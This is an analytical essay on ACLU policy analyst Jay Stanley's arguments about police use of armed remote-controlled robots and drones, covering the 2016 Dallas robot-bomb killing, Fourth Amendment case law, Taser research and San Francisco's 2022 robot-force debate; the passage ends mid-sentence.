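# Jay Stanley on Police Robots and Armed Remote-Controlled Machines

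## The Dallas killing and the law on police force

Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where he has worked since 2001, according to FirstNet, the US public-safety communications network. He and Crump wrote *Protecting Privacy From Aerial Surveillance* (2011), an early ACLU report on surveillance by domestic drones. He still writes about drones, and his most detailed recent work on them is *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (2026). Since 2016 he has also written about whether police should use remote-controlled machines to exert force on people.

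In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, used a remote-controlled ground robot to kill a man. Experts who spoke to Halcli and Frazee (2016), in *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say*, knew of no earlier case. American police departments already owned hundreds of ground robots, most of them for bomb disposal, as the law professor Elizabeth Joh noted in *Policing Police Robots* (2016). An officer drives such a robot from a distance and watches through its cameras. Besides handling explosives, it can carry a phone or food to someone in a standoff.

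### What happened in Dallas

*Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (Wanebo, 2018), a law-review article that relies mostly on press reports, gives the most detailed account. On the evening of 7 July, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest against the police killings of two black men, Alton Sterling and Philando Castile. Shortly before nine o'clock, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran, parked near the march and opened fire with a rifle. He killed five officers and wounded seven, according to James (2016) of the Congressional Research Service, and he also hit two civilians. He killed four of the officers at street level, then shot his way into an El Centro College building and killed the fifth from a second-floor window. About fifteen minutes after the first shots, police had him trapped in a back hallway on the second floor.

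The layout of that hallway matters a good deal to the legal argument. Johnson was in an alcove behind a brick corner. From the stairwell, officers would have had to cross some thirty feet of bare corridor to reach him, and the door on the other side opened within a few feet of his rifle. They had no line of sight to him. He, for his part, had no way out. (Many early reports put the standoff in a parking garage, an error that found its way into some of the legal commentary.)

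The standoff lasted more than four hours. Johnson and the police exchanged fire several times, and negotiations failed. He sang, taunted the negotiators, asked how many officers he had killed, said he wanted to kill more, and claimed to have planted bombs around downtown. At about half past midnight, the police chief, David Brown, asked his staff for ways to end the standoff. Fifteen minutes later they had a plan. Bomb-squad officers put a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it down the corridor and steered it round the corner. Johnson shot at the robot but didn't stop it. Just before 1:30 the officers set off the charge, which killed him.

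A person controlled the robot throughout. Wanebo thinks this so important that he refuses to call the machine a robot and writes "remotely controlled vehicle" instead. The law professor Michael Dorf, in Verdict's *What's the Matter With "Bomb Robots"?* (2016), pointed out that officers acted twice to carry out the killing, first sending the machine in and then choosing to detonate the bomb.

"We saw no other option but to use our bomb robot," Brown said the same morning, adding that the alternatives would have put officers in grave danger (Jacobo, 2016, *Robot Bomb Used to Kill Dallas Suspect Appears to Be First Time*). He later explained that he had feared Johnson might suddenly charge and kill several more people before anyone could stop him.

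In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. Dallas prosecutors must take every police shooting to a grand jury, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, so their doing so here is little indication of how they viewed this one. The outcome also doesn't settle whether police violated the Constitution, because a grand jury decides whether to bring criminal charges. The public never saw the evidence. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) lists the ballistics reports and the transcripts of the negotiations among the material withheld.

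### The constitutional test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures. Police seize a person when they use physical force to stop him, and killing him is the most extreme form of seizure. The force they use must therefore be reasonable. The Supreme Court explained what makes force reasonable in two decisions from the 1980s.

In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), an officer had shot an unarmed fifteen-year-old in the back of the head as he climbed a fence. The boy had taken ten dollars and a purse from a house. The old common-law rule let police kill a fleeing felon if they had no other way to stop him. The Court rejected that rule and held that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if they have probable cause to believe that the suspect threatens serious physical harm to them or to others.

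In *Graham v. Connor* (1989) the Court applied the same idea to all force that police use in stops and arrests. Judges must view the situation as a reasonable officer on the scene would have, without hindsight, and must disregard the officer's motives. They weigh how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or running away. They must also allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers often make in tense, fast-changing circumstances.

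In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a judge assessing police force must consider the totality of the circumstances, and that this inquiry "has no time limit". Officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and two seconds later fired the first of two shots, killing Barnes. The lower courts looked only at those two seconds, because the federal appeals court for the region had a rule that nothing earlier counted. The justices rejected that rule but did not decide whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself.

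Dallas is in the same federal circuit as Houston, so this bears directly on a case like Johnson's. Under the old rule, a judge might have asked only whether officers were in danger at the moment of the explosion. Now the judge would have to consider the whole night. It isn't obvious which side that helps. Johnson had killed five people, which makes it easier to believe he was about to attack again, but he had also spent four hours in one place without wounding anyone else. The Court did not say that officers with more time deserve less deference, or require them to choose the gentlest method available.

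### Stanley's reading of the law

In his first public analysis, within a day of the killing, Stanley told Jacobo that the choice of weapon "does not change the constitutional calculus." He said the test is whether the person poses an imminent threat to others and whether lethal force is "reasonable under the circumstances," which is a fair summary of *Garner* and *Graham*.

Five months later, in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, Stanley (2016) set out the position at more length, writing as "we" for the ACLU. He held that it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a remote-controlled robot, a gun or a fist. But he now allowed that a weapon may be unconstitutional if it is likely to cause pain and suffering that "shocks the conscience", or if it is so unreliable that it will probably harm bystanders. His example is chemical weapons, which meet both conditions.

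The exceptions seem right in substance, though Stanley may have set too high a standard for them. "Shocks the conscience" comes from due process cases, and in *Graham* the Supreme Court moved claims about force during arrests from that test to the Fourth Amendment. Under the Fourth Amendment, judges weigh the "nature and quality of the intrusion" against the government's reasons for it, so a needlessly agonising weapon would count against the police even if it did not shock the conscience.

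He did not apply the exceptions to the Dallas bomb, but the one about bystanders nearly applies. Some fifty students and teachers were under lockdown in the building, along with dozens of officers. Johnson had said he had bombs. If he had been carrying explosives, the police charge could have set them off too, and nobody could know how large the blast would be. Wanebo calls the decision reckless partly for this reason. The explosion hurt only Johnson, but that is a weak defence because a court has to judge the decision on what officers knew beforehand.

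In the December article, Stanley also changed his description of acceptable force from "reasonable under the circumstances", his wording in July, to "a reasonable last resort under the circumstances". The case law doesn't require force to be a last resort. The Supreme Court has said repeatedly that police need not use the least intrusive means, and Wanebo cites a string of appeals-court decisions that say the same. In one of them, *Plakas v. Drinski* (1994), the judges said that officers need not choose a less deadly alternative so long as the deadly force was reasonable. The reasoning is that a judge with time to think can nearly always come up with something else the police might have tried.

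Stanley's phrase still has some support. Dorf reads *Garner* as permitting deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if police cannot safely capture him alive, which is close to a last-resort rule. But Johnson wasn't fleeing, and Dorf himself doubts that *Garner* fits the case. Stanley also notes that state laws and local codes may govern robot force, and those can be stricter than the Constitution. However, his July wording was the accurate description of the federal constitutional test.

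### Was the killing lawful?

Two of the *Graham* factors are easy to apply, since Johnson's crime was extremely serious and he was resisting arrest with a rifle. The dispute is about whether he was still an immediate threat at 1:30 a.m.

Marjorie Cohn, a former president of the National Lawyers Guild, argued in Common Dreams (2016) that he was not, and that police had therefore executed him without trial. She argued that he was isolated, and that a robot that could carry a bomb to him could have carried tear gas instead. She cited an armed man in an Albuquerque motel room who surrendered in 2014 after police used a robot to deliver chemical munitions. If Johnson had surrendered too, officers could have questioned him about the bombs he claimed to have planted.

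Cohn was one of the writers who believed the standoff took place in a garage, and the real hallway makes her alternative look less promising. Wanebo considers the options one at a time. A Taser needs a line of sight. A stun grenade would have given officers only a few seconds to rush Johnson across open ground or through the door beside him. Tear gas works on people who want to live, and Johnson might well have used the gas as cover and come out shooting. Waiting would have let him decide what happened next. Wanebo's reasoning is good, but he found no evidence of whether the police had reasoned the same way. Waiting can also succeed. Three months later, in Palm Springs, California, a gunman who had killed two officers barricaded himself in his home and traded fire with police, who took him alive after twelve hours.

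Wanebo began his research believing that the killing was a summary execution and ended it calling the killing "reckless but reasonable". The bomb threat was the deciding factor. If the danger had been confined to the hallway, he writes, he might have concluded that Johnson was only in a position to become an imminent threat. But Johnson might have been able to set off a bomb elsewhere by phone at any moment.

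The bomb threat is the weakest part of Wanebo's case. If there were bombs on timers, killing Johnson destroyed the best chance of finding them, as Wanebo admits. Brown's main stated reason was also different: he feared that Johnson would charge at officers. Legally that difference doesn't matter much, since the test disregards motive. The fear of a charge seems the stronger ground, because Johnson had already run at one officer that night and shot him dead from close range, and he had kept firing during the standoff. Its strength depends partly on when he and the police last exchanged fire. Press accounts allow for anything from over an hour to a few moments before the explosion, and the unreleased records could presumably narrow that down.

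Based on the public facts, a court applying existing law would probably have found the killing lawful. Judges give officers wide discretion, and none of the cases required the police to keep waiting. Because the legal standard is permissive, such a ruling would not settle whether Dallas police could have ended the standoff without killing the suspect.

### Does distance change anything?

Several of the people who defended the police also thought the use of a robot was irrelevant, and Stanley agrees with them on this point. David Klinger, a criminologist, told Jacobo that when deadly force is justified police will use whatever is at hand, even a car, and that it was "ridiculous" to expect officers to walk into gunfire to shoot back. Dorf argued that if it would have been reasonable to shoot Johnson, it was reasonable to kill him with a bomb robot. Ryan Calo, a law professor who specialises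 in robotics, saw no new legal issue either, according to Fortune (2016). He thought people found the killing unsettling because they expect police to use guns.

Joh was less sure. Police may use deadly force to protect themselves or others, but in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police Believed to Be First to Use Robot Lethally*, she asked what that means "when the police may be far away." She writes in *Policing Police Robots* that the usual standards assume an officer who fears for her life, and that courts have deferred to that fear even when it was mistaken. Joh is mainly concerned there with future robots that act on their own, but the difficulty already arises with remote control, because a suspect who shoots at the machine may damage equipment but does not endanger the operator.

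Dallas is not the best test of her question, because officers were in the same corridor as Johnson and under fire. Suppose instead that the operator is across town and the suspect is alone in an empty, surrounded building. The suspect cannot reach anyone, so the operator cannot claim to be defending themselves or anyone else, and deadly force ought to fail the existing legal test. If the suspect is holding a hostage, the operator can still act to protect the hostage, regardless of distance.

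The deference is harder to address. Courts give officers latitude because they often have to decide in an instant, but an officer working through a robot usually doesn't. Wanebo proposes that judges first ask how much time police had. If police had enough time to think, the court should examine whether non-lethal options existed and anyone considered them, whether the situation was changing, and whether the suspect was an actual threat or only a possible one. Under *Barnes*, judges may consider all of this but don't have to be any stricter.

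Stanley can be right that a robot doesn't change the legal test and still understate how much it changes the facts. Police who can send in a machine can often wait, and that ought to make a killing harder to justify. He instead reached a stricter standard on policy grounds. His December article would limit remote force to extraordinary situations, mainly because he expected police to overuse it.

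## Why Stanley expects remote force to be overused

Stanley first argued against remote force in 2015, a year before the Dallas killing. He was writing about a North Dakota law that left police free to put Tasers and tear gas on drones.

### The North Dakota law

Rick Becker, a Republican state representative, wanted police to get a warrant before they used drones to look for evidence. His first bill, in 2013, also banned weapons on drones, but it failed. He tried again in January 2015 with House Bill 1328, which combined a warrant rule with a ban on all weapons. Bruce Burkett of the North Dakota Peace Officer's Association urged an amendment that limited the ban to lethal weapons, according to *N.D. Allows Less-Lethal Weapons on L.E. UAVs* (2015). The amended bill came out of committee on 19 February by nine votes to four, according to the North Dakota Legislative Branch's *Bill Actions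 for HB 1328* (2015). New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) quoted Becker's explanation that the police lobby had offered not to oppose the bill if the committee accepted its changes. He didn't fight the changes because he wanted at least the warrant rule to pass.

The law bans lethal weapons on drones but doesn't mention less-lethal ones, so Tasers are legal by omission. Becker went back to the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee (2017) to have less-lethal weapons added to the ban, but the House voted to keep them legal, as Say Anything Blog's *House Votes to Allow Non-Lethal Weapons on Drones After Heated Debate* reported. When the subject returned to the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee (2019), its chairman denied that the state had weaponised drones and said it had done "just the opposite". He had a point, because the 2013 bill had failed and the state had apparently not banned any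 weapon on a police drone before 2015.

The ACLU had supported the original bill, but Stanley (2015) called the amended one "a terrible idea". He had attended drone conferences with police and manufacturers for several years and could recall only one official, a Texas sheriff, who had even mused about arming drones. He hoped this consensus against arming drones would hold North Dakota's police back until the legislature changed the law.

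### The argument

Stanley made the same basic argument in 2015, in his December 2016 article on Dallas, and again in 2022. An officer who uses force through a machine takes little risk and makes little effort, and people do more of what becomes easier. The institutions that should restrain police are too weak to prevent the excess, so police will overuse force, meaning they will use it more often or in less serious situations than is justified.

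Stanley argues mostly by analogy that police will use force more when it is easier. In 2015 he compared armed drones to surveillance tools, which he said police overuse because they have become so cheap. In 2016 he added that having such machines in police stores and training programmes would itself make officers more likely to use them, since to someone with a hammer "everything looks more like a nail".

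In *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots*, Stanley (2022) pointed out that over 98 percent of police shootings since 2013 had led to no criminal charges against the officer. He had previously left the weakness of the existing checks mostly implicit. Many police shootings are lawful, so the charging rate would be low even if prosecutors did their job perfectly, and police also face lawsuits and internal discipline. But the figure does suggest that an officer deciding whether to use a robot would have little reason to fear prosecution.

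Stanley's confidence has varied. In 2015 he wrote that remote force "may" become too easy, and that overuse would then be inevitable. In 2016 he called overuse his biggest concern and wrote of a "risk" of abuse. By 2022 he was again calling overuse inevitable, this time without the "may". The evidence he cites doesn't get stronger in a way that would explain the change.

### Less-lethal weapons

Stanley thinks overuse is likely to be worse with Tasers and tear gas than with guns or bombs, because police see the stakes as lower and may use such weapons in riots, where it's hard to aim at the right person. In 2015 he asked readers to imagine the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, with police drones overhead firing beanbag rounds and tear gas into the crowd. The law is also looser for these weapons. The rule in *Garner* restricts only deadly force, so an officer using a less-lethal weapon only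 has to meet the general requirement of reasonableness.

Stanley expects remote force to be overused as the Taser has been. The Taser fires two wired darts and disables a person with an electric shock. Its sellers presented it as an alternative to the gun, and a shock is undeniably better than a bullet. But officers, he writes, came to use it routinely to make uncooperative people obey, and all too often to punish them for disrespect. He also insists that Tasers are not "nonlethal", citing a Guardian count of 39 people killed with them in the first part of 2015 and an Amnesty International finding that 90 percent of those who died were unarmed.

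Police often use Tasers on people who are resisting without a weapon, so one would expect most of the dead to be unarmed, as 90 percent were, even if every use had been proper. But the figure is evidence against the idea that Tasers mainly replace gunfire, because officers are supposed to shoot only people who pose a serious threat, and most such people are presumably armed.

### What happened when Chicago's police got Tasers

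The best test of the analogy is Ba and Grogger's *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (2018). The two economists start from a more exact version of Stanley's reasoning, in which an officer facing a resistant suspect weighs the time each option will take, the chance that someone gets hurt, and the chance of being disciplined. Officers may prefer a Taser to a gun on these grounds, in which case it replaces shootings. They may also prefer it to talking, in which case total force goes up. Researchers have called this second possibility "lazy cop syndrome".

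Until March 2010, Chicago issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. It then gave about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. Ba and Grogger compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among the sergeants and trainers, who already had Tasers. This comparison should remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a rise in crime. They had reports of 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015. The table gives monthly incidents per 100 officers.

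| | Jan 2005 to Feb 2010 | Mar 2010 to Aug 2012 | Sept 2012 to Dec 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Patrol officers, Tasers | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Sergeants and trainers, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

In the first two and a half years, force by patrol officers rose by about 0.28 incidents more than force by sergeants, an increase of roughly 10 percent that is only marginally statistically significant. In late 2012 the department bought a new model of Taser and retrained everyone. By then the manufacturer had added material to the training on health risks and officers' personal liability for excessive force. Ba and Grogger estimate that after these changes, having Tasers reduced patrol officers' total force by about 14 percent.

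That last estimate is less certain than it sounds. Patrol officers used force about as often after the retraining as they had before they got Tasers (2.63 against 2.59). The estimated fall comes almost entirely from sergeants using more force, so it is a real effect only if patrol officers would otherwise have followed the same upward trend. Ba and Grogger found no sign that the two groups had been diverging before 2010, which gives that assumption some support, but the cautious reading is that force rose at first and then came back down.

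Police officers suffered fewer injuries once patrols had Tasers, but civilians didn't, and police didn't fire their guns significantly less. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019) confirmed that second result with a different method. Other research has found a benefit for suspects too. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, describes a study in which Tasers and similar devices cut the likelihood of injury to suspects by 70 percent. But most studies of this kind compare incidents in which police used a Taser with incidents in which they used something else. They can't detect incidents that would have involved no force if the officer hadn't had a Taser, which are the ones that worry Stanley.

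The Chicago evidence therefore gives Stanley moderate support. A weapon that was easier to use probably led to more force for a while, and it brought civilians no measurable benefit. Oversight was also weak. The outside agency that should have investigated every Taser discharge lacked the staff, and from 2009 it investigated only those involving serious injury, death, a child or an elderly person. But patrol officers' use of Tasers fell by half after the retraining, which is hard to reconcile with the word "inevitable", though the study can't show that the retraining caused the drop, since both groups went through it. Ba and Grogger measured how much force police used, but had no way to judge how much of it was justified.

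Police also used more force in a randomised trial of Tasers in London, but the trial is not evidence for Stanley's view that officers use force because it is easy. Between June 2016 and June 2017, researchers assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 shifts of the City of London Police and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Officers with Tasers used force 48 percent more often, according to the University of Cambridge, but fired the Tasers only twice during the year. Barak Ariel, who led the study, thinks the sight of the weapon made suspects more aggressive and officers then responded. If he is right, an armed robot might provoke people in the same way.

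### Does distance make people readier to harm?

Tasers make force easier to use, but the officer is still within about thirty feet of the suspect. Stanley's argument also depends on what happens when the officer is away from the scene.

CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Rutchick tested this with ladybugs. More than 330 students operated a conveyor belt that appeared to carry the insects into a grinder, though it didn't actually kill any. Some students were in the room with the machine, while others worked it over Skype and believed it was elsewhere in California or across the country in Virginia. The remote students "killed" more ladybugs, and it made little difference which state they thought the machine was in. So being out of the room seems to matter more than distance, which would apply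 as much to an operator down the corridor as to one across town. But killing an insect at an experimenter's invitation is very different from shooting a person, and the students were not afraid and risked no punishment.

After Dallas, a writer at the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva cited a better-known set of experiments, in which the psychologist Joshua Greene asked people whether they would kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Thirty-one percent said yes if they had to push the victim off a footbridge by hand, 59 percent if they could use a switch, and 63 percent if the switch was far away. Nearly all of the increase comes from replacing the push with a switch, and moving the switch away adds only four points, so the results don't support the blog's claim that remoteness doubles the willingness to kill. A police officer with a gun can already kill without touching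 the victim, as the people with a switch could.

Taken together, these experiments make it plausible that distance loosens restraint. They don't tell us how much it would do so among trained officers.

### The officer who can wait

The most serious objection to Stanley is that distance also removes the main reason police give for shooting people, which is fear for their own lives. Welinder, in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force*, argues that a robot can make a threat less immediate, so that police can use milder force or wait. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023) make the case most fully in *Regulating Police Robots*. They argue that fear and stress impair judgement, and that an officer who isn't in danger can hold fire when the situation is ambiguous and give negotiators time to arrive. A robot can also, they say, get a Taser close to an armed man when an officer at a safe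 distance would have only a gun. The chief executive of a robot maker made a similar argument in Mic's *Police Robots Could Save Black Lives and Blue Lives*, saying that "time and space" could reduce casualties.

In all three posts, Stanley treats the operator's safety only as a cause of overuse and never considers that it might remove a motive for force. He comes closest in 2016, when he concedes that people can easily think up scenarios where an armed robot saves the day but replies that such scenarios are rare.

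Others have offered partial replies. The *Duck of Minerva* writer notes that the operator is still a person in a stressful situation, even if the robot feels no fear. Isaacs and colleagues worry that a suspect on a screen may seem less than human, and that nobody will feel responsible for a decision shared by several people. They add that a group might also be calmer, and they think the question needs more study.

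Whether an armed robot reduces harm depends largely on what police would have done without it. If they would have gone through the door and shot someone in fear, the robot may save a life. Hot Air's *The advent of police killer robots* (2016) quotes the law professor Seth Stoughton on a different case, in which a suspect has stopped firing and every officer is safely behind cover. Police in that position would probably not start a gun battle, but Stoughton asked whether commanders would be quicker to send in a robot. The officers in such a standoff can already wait, so the weapon only adds a way to attack without risk to themselves.

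Many shootings by frightened officers, like the one in *Barnes v. Felix*, also happen too fast for any robot to help. Drones could change this, at least for emergency calls. In Chula Vista, California, police drones reach the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for officers on the ground, according to police figures that Isaacs and colleagues cite. One drone operator there saw that a man reportedly waving a gun was holding a lighter, and told the officers who were on their way.

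That drone helped because it had a camera. Most of the benefits of waiting come from the machine's presence and don't require it to be armed. In June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento faced a wanted man sitting unresponsive in a dark garage with a large knife in his hand. They taped a magnet to a drone, flew it to within inches of him and pulled the knife away. They established only afterward that he was barely conscious and not lying in ambush, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). The case would be close to ideal for the objection if the deputies had not then sent in a police dog, which bit him. Time and information had removed any reason to shoot, but the deputies still used lesser force on a man who was no longer armed.

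The benefit that does require a weapon is replacing a gun with a Taser, and Stanley should answer the objection on this point. He could cite Chicago, where Tasers didn't reduce shootings, but officers there had to stand within range of the suspect, a limit that a robot would remove. Ba and Grogger also mention a training exercise in which officers faced a potentially lethal attack. Seventeen of the 32 officers without Tasers fired their guns, compared with seven of the 32 who had them. The test was small and staged, but it suggests that officers will sometimes choose the milder weapon if they can.

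### Accuracy and hacking

Stanley also claims that remote force is less accurate, so it could hit the wrong people even if police used it rarely. An officer at the scene can look all around, hear and smell what is happening, and pick up on things intuitively, while a remote operator relies on a camera feed. The radio link may also degrade, wind may push a drone off its aim, and someone may hack the machine.

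Ryan Calo, who saw no new legal issue in Dallas, agrees with Stanley about perception. He told Roberts (2016), in *Why It's Legal for Police to Kill With a Robot*, that armed robots in routine stops would "diminish situational awareness" and make it easier for encounters to escalate. The Sacramento deputies had a drone in the garage and still couldn't tell an unconscious man from one waiting to attack. But the lighter in Chula Vista shows that a camera can correct mistakes as well as cause them. A fair assessment would compare the camera's view with what officers could see without it, and in a barricade they often can't see anything.

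Isaacs and colleagues share Stanley's concern about malfunctions and hacking, and note that civilian drones have fallen on people's heads. Stanley points out that people have hacked drones, cars and medical devices. He gives no example involving a police robot, so his concern about hacking is more a reasonable precaution than a response to a demonstrated danger.

Engineers can reduce all of these problems with better cameras and more secure links. But these improvements would also make remote force easier to use, so if Stanley is right about overuse, they would lead to more of it.

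### The record since Dallas

In 2022 Stanley called the Dallas killing the country's "first and only robot use of deadly force". No second killing by an American police robot seems to have come to light by late 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against armed police robots, had good reason to mention one in its 2026 warning about them, but it cites none.

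Har and Lauer (2022), in *Police can now legally use killer robots*, describe two standoffs in Maine in which police used robots to place explosives against buildings. In 2018, police meant to knock down an outside wall but brought down the roof instead. The man inside survived the collapse and being shot twice afterwards. In 2020, they blew a door off, and officers shot and killed the suspect when he came out shooting. Stanley's statement is correct if it means killings by robot, but the collapsed roof shows that a robot's explosive can do more damage than police intend.

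Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, remembered a "spray of doom" in the months after Dallas about what police would do with robots. Six years later, he had heard of very little happening. Part of this counts against Stanley's expectation of overuse, because other departments with bomb squads could have copied the Dallas robot bomb at any time, and none seems to have done so in ten years.

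However, a bomb is a poor test of what happens when force becomes easy. It takes specialists to prepare, and Lomax himself pointed out that it can damage buildings and hurt bystanders, which makes it too risky for many city departments. Stanley's prediction is about cheap machines that come with a weapon, and American police have hardly any. Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin had banned armed drones by 2015. Oakland's police dropped a plan for robots with shotguns after a public outcry, though they still intended to fit them with pepper spray. Michael White, a criminologist, told Har and Lauer that departments may decline to buy armed robots because their communities don't want them. This kind of restraint affects what departments buy, so it is little evidence of how officers would behave once they had the weapons.

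It may not last, either. EFF argues that whether police drones carry weapons now depends more on manufacturers' ethical commitments than on law. The chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, said in 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its products. He was not talking about police, so EFF's concern is partly an inference. Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned autumn 2026 trials in Georgia and Florida schools of drones that crash into an attacker or spray him with an irritant.

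Haiti's security forces have used armed drones heavily. From March 2025 to January 2026 they killed at least 1,243 people in 141 strikes with explosive quadcopters, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. Human Rights Watch counted 43 adult civilians and 17 children among the dead, according to Chronicle.lu's *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026). One drone exploded by accident at a police base and killed two officers. A task force that includes police units carried out drone attacks outside the national police's oversight, and the UN's human rights chief has called the lethal force against gangs unnecessary and disproportionate, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Haiti is fighting gangs that hold much of its capital, so it is a poor guide to what police in Dallas or Chicago would do. But it shows how quickly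 killings can mount when a force has cheap armed drones and is accountable to almost nobody.

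## From an emergency exception to a ban

In December 2016 Stanley accepted that police might sometimes be right to kill someone with a remote-controlled robot, but in December 2022 he wanted the law to ban police from using robots for any kind of force. He described the problem with the same image both times.

### The pyramid

In 2016 Stanley described a pyramid of situations in which police might consider using a robot. The Dallas standoff, as police described it, was at the very tip, above a much larger base of situations in which remote force would be wrong. He therefore argued for an emergency exception that would let police use remote force only in extraordinary situations, against "truly imminent threats to life". He asked policymakers to closely monitor the machines that departments acquired, but didn't ask them to forbid any ground robot.

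He was already stricter about drones. He defended the ACLU's support for a ban on arming them but accepted an exception for ground robots, although he said the reasons for the ban were basically the same as his worries about ground robots. The only difference he cited was one of degree. Drones are faster and more mobile, so police are more likely to use them far from the operator.

In 2022, Stanley widened the pyramid to include every instance of police force, many of them "totally unjustified". He put "movie-plot scenarios" at the tip, the stories people invent to show that an armed robot could be useful. This time he concluded that police should not use robots to harm or control anyone.

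Dallas doesn't fit the second version well, because it actually happened and was Stanley's example of the tip in 2016. In 2022 he mentions it as the only American killing by robot, but doesn't say whether he still thinks it might have been appropriate.

Stanley neither acknowledges the change nor explains it. He introduces the overuse argument with "As we have long argued", which is true of the argument, but the ban was new. He may have wanted a more consistent position, since his objections to armed drones had always applied to ground robots too. Robot dogs may also have influenced him. They had weakened the one distinction he relied on, because a machine that can climb stairs is closer to a drone than a bomb-disposal robot is. He may also have been responding to police in San Francisco, who had just asked for an emergency exception much like the one he had once been willing to allow.

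### San Francisco

California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), passed in 2021, requires police and sheriffs to publish an inventory of their military equipment, including tear gas, assault rifles, armoured vehicles, drones and robots, and propose a policy for using it. After a public hearing, elected officials approve or reject the policy.

San Francisco's police had more than a dozen working robots, acquired between 2010 and 2017 and used mostly for bombs and hazardous materials. None carried a weapon. The department had never addressed the use of force by robot, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). So if San Francisco had faced a situation like the one in Dallas a few years earlier, it would have had no specific rule about robots to apply.

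The department's first draft didn't say how police could use the robots, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* (2022). Staff of the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation that had lobbied against the policy for months, wrote that account. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence that barred police from using robots to exert force against any person. The police replaced it with language that allowed them to kill people with robots.

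The permission applied only when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and "outweighs any other force option", which presumably meant that no other kind of force would be enough. As written, this was close to Stanley's 2016 rule.

EFF (2022) objected mainly to a looser sentence that listed when police could use robots at all. The list included arrests, searches under a warrant and "critical incidents", so EFF warned that police might bring armed robots to any arrest, or even to a protest. The clause on deadly force would still have restricted the use of those weapons, but commanders would find it much easier to use an armed robot that was already at the scene.

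The police chief, William Scott, called robot force "a last resort option" and said the city needed it because mass violence was becoming more common. His department said a robot might, for example, carry an explosive charge to break into a building and disorient or incapacitate an armed person inside. Only the chief, one assistant chief or one deputy chief could authorise this. The department classed the charge as intermediate force, but would move it to a higher category if it killed or seriously injured someone. This classification is odd because a commander has to decide whether to use the charge before anyone knows the result.

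Police also cited the 2017 massacre in Las Vegas, where a man fired on a concert crowd from a hotel window. The AFSC writers reply that questioning had made clear that a lethal robot would not have been safe or effective there. They don't explain why, but the timing supports them. The Las Vegas gunman fired for about ten minutes, while in Dallas almost an hour passed between the chief's request for ideas and the explosion, and the gunman there was already trapped.

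On 29 November 2022 the supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. The ACLU of Northern California, an affiliate separate from Stanley's national office, responded that "remote triggers are easier to pull", as quoted in Reason's *San Francisco Votes To Allow Killer Robots*. City law requires a second vote, so opponents had a week to organise. They demonstrated outside City Hall on 5 December, and the next day the supervisors reversed themselves and banned the use of robots for deadly force.

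Accounts of that vote differ. In the AFSC account, five supervisors switched sides and the ban passed eight to three, which is consistent with three having opposed the policy from the start. The Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reports a unanimous vote. Perhaps the two counts refer to different motions. The supervisors also sent the question back to a committee so the police could try again, according to Lartey's *What San Francisco's Killer Robots Debate Tells Us About Policing* (2022). In February 2023 the police said they might, according to The Rutherford Institute's *Rutherford Institute Urges San Francisco Police Commission Not to Expand Power*.

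The ban appears to still be in place. In June 2026 EFF described San Francisco as the first city to adopt one. Its only criticism was that the ban was too narrow, because a sound policy would cover drones as well as ground robots, and less-lethal force as well as deadly force. The omission of drones matters more than it did in 2022. San Francisco's police have flown them regularly since 2024, and Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that this use has gone beyond the department's written policy and escaped local and state oversight. They object to surveillance and don't accuse the police of arming anything.

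Stanley says residents learned about the robots because of AB 481, and the AFSC writers think the city would have no ban without it. They also admit that most California officials approve whatever the police propose unless somebody organises against it. By that account, San Francisco's first vote was normal and its second was unusual. But the law still gives opponents a chance to object. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes routine hearings that have turned into fights over police drones, partly because of the 2021 law.

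Stanley also took the "near unanimous protests" as evidence that the public agreed with him. But nearly everyone who attends a protest against killer robots already opposes them, so the protests don't show what most residents wanted. They do show that opponents cared enough to change five votes.

### The case for a ban

Stanley's argument in 2022 has three parts. The situations in which an armed robot would help are rare, the law protects almost all officers who use force wrongly, and so the harm of arming robots would "far outweigh any benefits". He doesn't attempt a calculation. He had, however, set out what one would need to cover in a 2021 post on robot dogs, the ACLU's *Robot Police Dogs are Here. Should We be Worried?* Anybody can come up with a "Hollywood scenario", he wrote there, so communities should ask:

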